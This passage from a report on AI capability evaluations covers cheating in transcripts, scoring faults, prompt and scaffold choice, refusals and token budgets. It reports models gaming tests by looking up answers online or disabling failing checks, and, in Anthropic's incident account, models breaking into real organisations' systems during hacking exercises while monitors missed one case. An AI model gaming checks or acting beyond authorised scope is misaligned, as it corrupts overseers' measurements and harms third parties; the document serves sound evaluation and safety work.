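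Cheating is especially easy to miss in a small sample. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report a search of CAISI's old transcripts. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Models found answers online in at least 0.3 percent of Cybench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, they looked up later versions of the code in at least 0.1 percent of transcripts, and in at least 0.2 percent they disabled the checks that would have failed them. In at least 4.8 percent of transcripts from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, models crashed the target server when they should have exploited a particular flaw.

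If 4.8 percent of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 91 percent chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.952^50). If 0.3 percent do, the chance is only 14 percent. This is why NIST warns that spot checks may not be enough and suggests using AI tools to search every transcript. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing the loopholes and writing clear rules into the task, such as whether the model may search the internet. Evaluators can do both before they see the target model, though only for the loopholes they know about.

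### What stand-ins miss

A stronger model may find loopholes that no stand-in did. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, and that more capable agents will probably find more creative ones. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The staff who write those evaluations are experienced and have many models to practise on. An evaluator with less experience should assume that some loopholes remain and arrange beforehand for someone to read the target's successful transcripts as well as the failed ones.

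Better models can also expose faults in the scoring. A bug in HCAST, one of METR's task collections, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, understated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 percent because its scoring allowed too small a margin around the right answer. Evaluators had already used both tests on earlier models. A scorer that wrongly rejects correct work has little effect on scores when models rarely produce correct work, but the error grows as models improve.

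The same problem affects long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest hacking range, so its transcripts could not have shown whether the final stages worked. A scripted solution can check those stages, but only along the route its writer had in mind. Evaluators can also start a stand-in partway through, with the earlier steps already done, to see whether a model can understand the later instructions and use the later tools. This works even if no public model could have reached that point by itself.

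Models differ in ways that have little to do with strength. Developers train their models to call tools in particular ways, and Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes models do worse in outsiders' scaffolds. A new model may send commands in a format that none of the stand-ins used, or refuse a task that all of them attempted. Using stand-ins from several developers makes such surprises less likely. The target's predecessor is usually the best single choice because it probably most resembles the target, but the developer may have changed the command format or the refusal training since.

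### Whether tuning carries over

Evaluators also tend to tune a test while repairing it. They reword an instruction until the stand-in follows it, or add a tool that the stand-in uses well. If these changes suit only the stand-in, they could make the target look weaker than it is.

Researchers have studied this mostly on ordinary programming and office work. In five studies from 2026, software repeatedly revised a scaffold around one model, and researchers then ran the final scaffold unchanged on other models. The studies are *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues), *MemoHarness*, *AutoSaddler*, *Harness^2* and *VERSE*. For each of the other models, the table compares its score in the revised scaffold with its score in a standard one.

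| Study | Source model | Recipient | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Models from three other families | +5.1 to +10.1 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | +3.8 to +23.3 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 |
| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | +17.3 (coding) |
| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.3 (coding), +6.4 (office work) |
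| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 and +1.1 |
| *VERSE* | A small model | A different model | Close to zero, averaged over ten scaffolds |

A borrowed scaffold usually helped, and on average it did no harm. But several of the larger gains came from giving a weaker model a scaffold developed on a strong one. A blind test requires the opposite, taking a scaffold from today's models to a better one, and those gains were small. Moving a scaffold from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the closest match to an evaluator practising on the target's predecessor, gained almost nothing on coding and 6.4 points on office work. GLM-5 gained most in both studies that included it, so the size of the gain may depend more on how badly the standard scaffold suited the recipient than on how good the borrowed one was.

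Two of the studies suggest which changes carry over to other models. In *VERSE*, a tool that avoided a common problem with punctuation in typed commands helped other models, but fixes for the small model's own habits did not. Lin and colleagues tested the parts of their scaffold separately. The tools, the memory and the software that manages each run all raised the score, but the rewritten instructions lowered it. Evaluators with only stand-ins should therefore focus on tools and error handling, and be wary of giving the model long advice on how to behave.

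Prompts alone transfer less reliably between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six automatic methods to improve a one-sentence instruction for solving chess puzzles. They then took the best prompt for each of seven models and tried it on seven other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt developed on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model most but made five of the seven others worse. A prompt developed on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, more than any method achieved on DeepSeek directly.

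Other studies of prompts also give mixed results:

- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points on four kinds of programming task when a model used advice drawn from its own work, and 1.3 points with another model's advice. On two of the four, borrowed advice lowered the average score slightly.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 percent on a test of whether one statement follows from another. About 90 percent of individual answers stayed the same.
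- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and tried them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. They usually helped, but less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the original prompt.

These losses are small compared with the faults that Zhu and Kirgis found in the tests themselves, so an evaluator with limited time should repair tasks and scorers before refining the wording. But most of the scaffold results only compare a borrowed scaffold with a standard one. To estimate the elicitation gap in a blind test, an evaluator would also have to tune a scaffold on the recipient and measure how much better it does. The programming study made that comparison for prompts and found a loss of 2.2 points. None of these studies used a dangerous capability test, where a weak scaffold could make a long attack fail at an early step and so lower the score far more.

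### Checking the environment itself

Stand-in models can reveal a broken task by getting stuck on it, but they may miss a gap in the test environment's isolation because many runs will never encounter it. Several of Anthropic's hacking tests had such a gap in 2026, and nobody noticed for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models in capture-the-flag exercises had broken into three real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments supplied by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the internet open without either company knowing. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet and found that six involved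 break-ins. It didn't publish how many of the other runs used the faulty environments, so the rate there may have been much higher. But an evaluator could easily have done a few dozen trial runs without seeing anything wrong.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. This time the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. In total, seven runs had reached real systems, and each full run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The UK institute's incident with Mythos 5, which involved 19 unauthorised actions, had a different cause. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

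The models behaved very differently in the faulty environments. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

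An evaluator who ran that simulated exercise five times with a model that acts harmfully in 30 percent of runs would have about a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of seeing no harmful action, and might conclude that the environment was safe. With a more cautious stand-in, the chance would be higher still. The target might then behave like Mythos 5. A stand-in's good behaviour therefore doesn't show that the environment is sealed.

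Evaluators don't need a model to check whether the test environment can reach the internet. They can run a script inside it that tries to contact outside addresses, and rerun the script after every change to the set-up. Anthropic wrote that careful checks of every internet path, together with live monitoring of the runs, would have revealed the problem sooner. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, which a quick search would have shown. Running a known solution in the final environment would also show whether the intended target was reachable. In two of the incidents, the models looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching the intended target. Anthropic later said it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within bounds.

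Clearer instructions help less reliably. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Searching the transcripts afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested its new AI monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the old incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Evaluators should therefore also keep a log of network connections, which records what left the environment regardless of what the model wrote.

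## Choosing prompts, answer formats and agent scaffolds in advance

Once the tasks work, an evaluator still has to choose the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the scaffold. In a blind test, the first version is final. Sensible differences in wording usually change scores by a few points, but an unsuitable answer format or scaffold can keep the test from detecting most of what a model can do.

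### How much the wording matters

Older language models were sensitive to details that a person would hardly notice. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and the text after it. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, but the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models. A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, so trying formats on a stand-in model would not have revealed the right one.

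Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models in 12 differently worded templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method looked for an answer in a fixed form or compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Under this method, Gemma 2, a small open model, scored anywhere from 25 to 90 percent on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. The other method used a second AI model to judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, which reduced the standard deviation across templates from 28 points to half a point. Both methods gave steady results on a set of maths problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

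People checked a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with the AI judge. For 73 percent of the questions they checked, all 12 templates led to the same verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was only 52 percent, but the average score hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A long test can therefore give a steady total even when results on individual questions depend on the wording. Many dangerous capability tests have only a handful of tasks at the hardest level, too few for such changes to cancel out.

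Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to changes that don't affect a question's meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made such changes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost from the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
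|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Proofreading the test can prevent most of the losses in the top row. The bottom row is closest to a choice between two sensible wordings, and Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing there. GPT-5 lost more, but it ran at its minimum reasoning setting, which a serious test of dangerous abilities would avoid. Each figure is also the worst of several single runs, so some of the loss is chance.

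Wording matters most on tasks that a model can only partly do. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 24 versions of each question from six tests and counted how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. A model's score on a test explained 92 percent of the variation in this consistency. Every model judged at least 95 percent of film reviews correctly, and the models were fully consistent on 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. If their errors had been scattered at random, they would have been fully consistent on only 33 to 54 percent, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain the consistency.

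The study left out closed models and tasks that require tools. If the pattern holds for these too, it is a problem for blind tests, because evaluators most want to know about tasks that the best models are only beginning to manage.

### Using several prompts

An evaluator shouldn't spend days refining the wording of one sentence when it changes the score by only a few points. The greater danger is that a prompt fails outright on the target model, as Thomas and colleagues' fixed prompts did on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The best protection against this is to write several different prompts.

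Suppose the target model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks with half of all plausible prompts, and on only 10 percent with the other half, perhaps because it refuses or misunderstands what to submit. An evaluator who picks one prompt blindly will record 30 percent on average (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10), but any single test will show about 50 percent or about 10, and the evaluator won't know which kind of prompt produced the result. With four independently chosen prompts, the chance that at least one comes from the better half is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 percent.

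Testing every task with all four prompts takes four times as many runs as using one. Reporting the best of the four scores also inflates the result. Suppose the wording makes no difference, the true success rate is 30 percent, and each prompt gets 50 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the four scores vary independently, the highest will average almost 37 percent.

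Choosing the prompt on separate tasks, as the AI Security Institute does, solves both problems, and the evaluator can write the selection rule into the plan. For example, a script could try four prompts on 20 spare tasks, then use the best one on the 80 scored tasks, without anyone looking at the target model's output in between. This takes 160 runs, whereas trying all four prompts on the scored tasks would take 320. In the example above, a suitable prompt would solve about ten of the spare tasks and an unsuitable one about two, so the script would rarely choose an unsuitable one.

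If the plan already allows several attempts at each task, using a different prompt each time requires no extra attempts. Suppose the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, and all the tasks are equally hard. Using four different prompts solves 76 percent of tasks on average (1 − 0.7^4, where 0.7 is the average chance that an attempt fails), compared with 64 percent when one blindly chosen prompt is used for all four attempts.

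All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Four paraphrases by the same person probably share faults, so if one confuses the model, the others may too. It is better to vary the substance of the prompts. One might be very short, another might set out the rules and the exact submission format, and a third might ask for a plan before any action. Sclar and colleagues advise reporting the range of scores across prompts as well as a single figure. A wide range suggests that the test depends heavily on its wording and that a fifth prompt might have produced a higher score.

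### What form the answers should take

The form of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions on five models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the models scored 9.2 points higher with multiple choice. Guessing raises multiple-choice scores. With four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 62.5 percent. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the models did worse with multiple choice, giving acceptable answers 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent on open-ended questions.

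The answer format should suit the threat being tested. Someone trying to grow a pathogen won't have four options to choose from, so open-ended questions are closer to the real task than multiple-choice ones. They are also harder to score, and in a blind test the evaluator can't see beforehand how the target model phrases its answers. Asking some questions in both formats provides a partial check on the scoring. If the model picks the right option far more often than it writes the right answer, someone should read the written answers before trusting the low score.

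Agents that produce correct work can also lose marks because of how they format their answers. METR ran into this problem in February 2026 when it tried two unfamiliar scaffolds on its own tasks. Its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces. A researcher saw that the new scaffolds did much worse than the old ones on certain tasks, read those transcripts, found the problem and corrected the scores.

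An evaluator can prevent many scoring errors in advance. The scorer should ignore spacing and capital letters where they don't matter, and accept equivalent numbers and units. For free-text answers, an AI judge can decide whether each one means the same as the correct answer. Whoever runs the test should also keep the model's original replies. The evaluator can then fix a faulty scorer without running the model again, though fixing a faulty prompt would still require a new run.

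The scorer should also sort every response into one of three groups: an answer, a refusal, or malformed output, meaning a reply that the software can't read. Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It answers 20 correctly and 20 wrongly, refuses 50, and sends ten malformed replies. There are three ways to summarise this:

| Treatment of the 60 refusals and malformed replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 20% |
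| Leave them out | 50% |
| Assume the model could have answered them all correctly | 80% |

The evaluator doesn't know the true figure, only that it probably lies between 20 and 80 percent. Even the middle figure can mislead, because refusals aren't random. If the model refuses mostly the hardest questions, its score on the rest will overstate its knowledge. The evaluator should therefore report all the counts.

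Malformed replies are easier to fix. The scaffold can send a standard message asking for the same answer in the right form and record how often it does so. This works for any model, and the evaluator can test it on a mock interface beforehand.

### When a refusal looks like inability

Dubois and colleagues found that models don't always refuse openly. If the scorer only checks whether the model found a hidden string, a model that gives up on purpose gets the same score as one that tried and failed. But the model that gave up might still complete the whole task for an attacker who phrased the request differently or trained it further to remove the refusals.

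Whether refusals should count against the measured ability depends on the threat. If the concern is what ordinary users can do with the public product, refusals are part of the protection, and the evaluator should test the version that the developer will release. If the concern is someone who steals the weights, or a skilled attacker who bypasses the safeguards, refusals offer little protection. The evaluator then needs to know what the model can do without refusals, and testing a helpful-only model is the most direct way to find out.

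An evaluator who can't revise the prompts needs this version more than one who can. It is worth asking for when the target's predecessor refused more than a few percent of the tasks, when nobody outside the developer will read the transcripts, or when a low score would support a claim that the model is safe. The evaluator has to ask early because the developer may need time to arrange secure access.

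The evaluator should also ask exactly what the developer removed. METR, for instance, doesn't define the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave it. A developer could switch off a filter that blocks dangerous output without removing the model's own tendency to refuse, so the model could still refuse during a test. Running some harmless tasks on both the ordinary and helpful-only versions helps check that they are about equally capable.

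If the developer won't provide a helpful-only model, the evaluator can make refusals less likely by stating in some of the prompts, truthfully, that the exercise is an authorised test. The evaluator can also include harmless tasks that need the same skill, since a model that refuses to attack a mock hospital but easily solves equally difficult practice puzzles probably has the skill. Neither method is as good as removing the refusals, so the report should still state how many times the model refused.

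### When a simple scaffold is enough

For agent tasks, the evaluator also has to choose a scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness. Developers have put great effort into coding scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so one might expect these to get much better performance from a model than an evaluator's generic scaffold.

METR found no such advantage. Most of its measurements use one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the simpler one, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals to select the best. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5 in both. It then repeatedly resampled its data to see how much chance affected the results. Claude Code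 produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that developers built these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until the end. METR's versions of the two products also had minor flaws, and METR tested the general GPT-5 although a version trained for Codex existed. The researcher doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but a twofold difference would be enough to misjudge whether a model crosses a safety threshold.

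Other studies of coding and computer work mostly agree that the average differences are small:

- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, so the choice also affects how far a fixed token budget will go.
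- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with three fuller ones on 58 chains of programming requests. Across four models, none of the fuller scaffolds did better, and in five of the 12 comparisons they did clearly worse.
- *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds on a set of hard tasks and found no difference on average. Each scaffold was the best one for at least one of the models.
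- In *ShellBench* (2026), which ran 11 models in five scaffolds, the choice of model explained 95.7 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold only 0.36 percent.

The *ShellBench* result is less reassuring than it sounds. The 11 models ranged from very small to very capable, so differences between models were bound to account for most of the variation. Among the five best models, scaffolds explained 16.5 percent of the variation. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 9.9 points for a typical model in this group, compared with 6.2 points across all 11 models. The 9.9-point gap is more relevant because dangerous capability tests mainly concern the strongest models.

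Average results also hide unusual effects of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared Inspect, a generic framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with scaffolds associated with particular model families. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own family's scaffold than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. A Qwen model had similar totals in two scaffolds, but its results differed on 134 of 570 cases, 75 of which it solved only in the first scaffold and 59 only in the second. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change which of two models did better on a test.

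In a blind test, the evaluator has to choose one of these pairings without knowing whether it is a good one. Even if the average effect across models is zero, the model being tested could score seven points lower.

### When the scaffold hides ability

Some scaffold differences are far larger, and one of the biggest appeared in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. Scores compare the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the organiser, used a simple standard scaffold to test every model under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which drew on 160 replays of their attempts.

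OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did poorly, and the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to memory. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew too long, the scaffold also cut off the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of cutting old moves, used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

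OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the percentage scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
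| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

An evaluator using the standard scaffold and the low setting would have concluded that the model was bad at these games. With the adapted scaffold, the model could do almost all of them, and its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did better with the adapted setup, scoring 100 percent compared with 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

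ARC Prize still reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard scaffold compares models under the same conditions, with each model choosing what to write down and remember. The adapted scaffold shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

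For a dangerous capability test, the adapted score matters more. An attacker has no need to delete the model's reasoning to keep a comparison fair. Anyone can switch on these features through OpenAI's public interface, so a test without them measures less than an ordinary customer could achieve.

Scaffolds can also matter outside puzzle games. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and working through several steps. One scaffold was ReAct, another had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Starace registered the design and predictions beforehand and gave each model three attempts per question.

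On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in ReAct and 84 percent in the three-role scaffold. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on the same questions.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that a fault in Anthropic's interface spoiled; counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, and the two scaffolds that shared tools worked about equally well for Opus, so the tools may explain much of the difference. They can't explain all of Starace's results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86 percent with the plan-first scaffold and 75 percent with the three-role one, using the same tools. All the models ran with their extended reasoning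 switched off, so the gaps may differ in normal use.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* found, by Starace's account, that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the answer format stayed the same. That result about behaviour is more reassuring than Starace's own result about ability. Evaluators shouldn't assume it also holds for hacking tests, where a model has to complete a long series of steps and one missing tool can end the attempt.

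The coding studies and ARC-AGI-3 may disagree because their tasks place different demands on memory. In a coding task, much of the work remains on disk, and a model that loses track can reread its files. In the puzzle games, the model had only its recent moves and brief notes. If this explanation is right, a simple scaffold should be enough when the model has the tools it needs and the task either fits within its memory or leaves a readable record. It would hide ability when a long task depends on conclusions that the scaffold discards. Hacking a network falls in between, because the model can save notes and stolen passwords in files but may also need to remember why it ruled out a route.

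### Choosing a scaffold blind

Adding parts to a scaffold is a poor way to prepare for an unknown model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, found that complexity doesn't predict how well a scaffold works. A minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as a full-featured one. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, developers' own published scores on software repair tasks were still 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. The survey attributes this gap to details such as prompts, extra computation and choosing among several candidate answers.

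The evaluator should therefore start with a simple scaffold that has already worked with models from several developers. In *When Agents Fail*, a scaffold called OpenCode came closest on average to each model's best result, and did about equally well with all three models tested. This consistency is more useful in a blind test than a top score with one model. The evaluator should also state in the instructions that no user will reply, since several of the failures METR saw came from using interactive products for tasks that run without a user.

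Evaluators should take particular care with the scaffold's memory. The scaffold should keep the model's reasoning between steps wherever the developer's interface allows it, and summarise old material before deleting it. OpenAI publicly recommends both settings, so an evaluator can learn about them without access to an unreleased model. The evaluator can check that the software works by testing both settings on the target's predecessor, provided that the two models use the same interface.

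The developer can tell the evaluator much more without letting anyone query the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Such a guide can explain how the model is meant to call tools, how to preserve its reasoning and which settings the developer uses in its own products. It reveals much less than the weights would. An evaluator preparing a blind test should request a guide before freezing the scaffold, and ask the developer which recommended settings the test leaves out.

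If there is money for a second scaffold, the evaluator can register in advance both the generic scaffold and either the developer's own or one built from the developer's guide. Starace points out that even one alternative can show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. Running a sample of tasks on both, including several of the longest, would be enough to expose a gap like the one in ARC-AGI-3. If the two scaffolds give similar scores, the evaluator has some evidence that neither is badly unsuitable, though both could still lack the same tool. If one gives a much higher score, the evaluator should compare that score with the safety threshold and treat the lower one as the result of a fault in the set-up.

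## Setting the compute budget in advance

Evaluators also have to decide how long a model may work on each task. Most set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. Agents use tokens quickly because they reread their history at every step. Rereading a history of 100,000 tokens at each of 300 steps uses 30 million tokens, however little the model writes.

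In a blind test, evaluators can only choose the budget by testing stand-in models. They might raise it until the stand-ins' scores stop improving, then freeze it. A better model may still be making progress when the budget runs out, and the test will then record a failure on a task the model would have finished with more compute.

### Why a cap chosen on older models is too low

Until late 2025, evaluators lost little by setting modest caps. Many models got stuck early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. But in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security firm Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million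 tokens to 50 million.

A token cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) identifies the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This minimum tended to be higher for tasks that take a skilled person longer. A cap of 2 million tokens might therefore make no difference to a 20-minute task but make a 20-hour task impossible, whatever the model's ability.

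Estimates of a model's time horizon therefore depend heavily on the token cap. AISI put the 80 percent horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, though the second figure is rough because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect. When the firm raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

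The cap also changes how fast models seem to improve. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one (4.7 / 1.6). An evaluator who uses a small-budget trend to forecast how long the tasks need to be will probably make them too short.

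AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, but the evidence is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that the largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Under either pattern, a cap set for older models is too low for newer ones, which can keep improving after older models have stopped.

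### What larger budgets reveal

The most detailed evidence comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. All five authors list AISI as an affiliation, and AISI's post draws on the same data, so the two don't count as independent findings. The team ran six models, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, on five tests:

- TerminalBench, a set of jobs on a computer's command line
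- SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench, health questions that a program marks against doctors' checklists

They added AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 narrow cyber tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a mock company network. This brought the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

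The scaffold was a simple ReAct loop. The team raised budgets to between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the common settings for most of the tests. When a model's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though on the five main tests a separate AI judge ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

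The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest. The column for a tenfold increase spreads each gain evenly over the rise in budget on a logarithmic scale, which makes the tests easier to compare.

| Test | Usual budget | New cap | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase | At the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six models still improving |
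| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Newer models mostly still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Mostly flat |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | All six flat |
| Narrow cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten still improving |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five still improving |

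TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its cap was barely above the highest usual budget. Relative to the increase in budget, its scores rose almost as steeply as those on FrontierMath. This also helps explain AISI's report that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 percent on the two software tests. Most of that improvement came within the range of budgets evaluators already use, so those who choose the low end miss it.

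Results varied widely between models around the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used a strict definition of "flat", which required a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling, so a model that gained half a point in that doubling counted as still improving.

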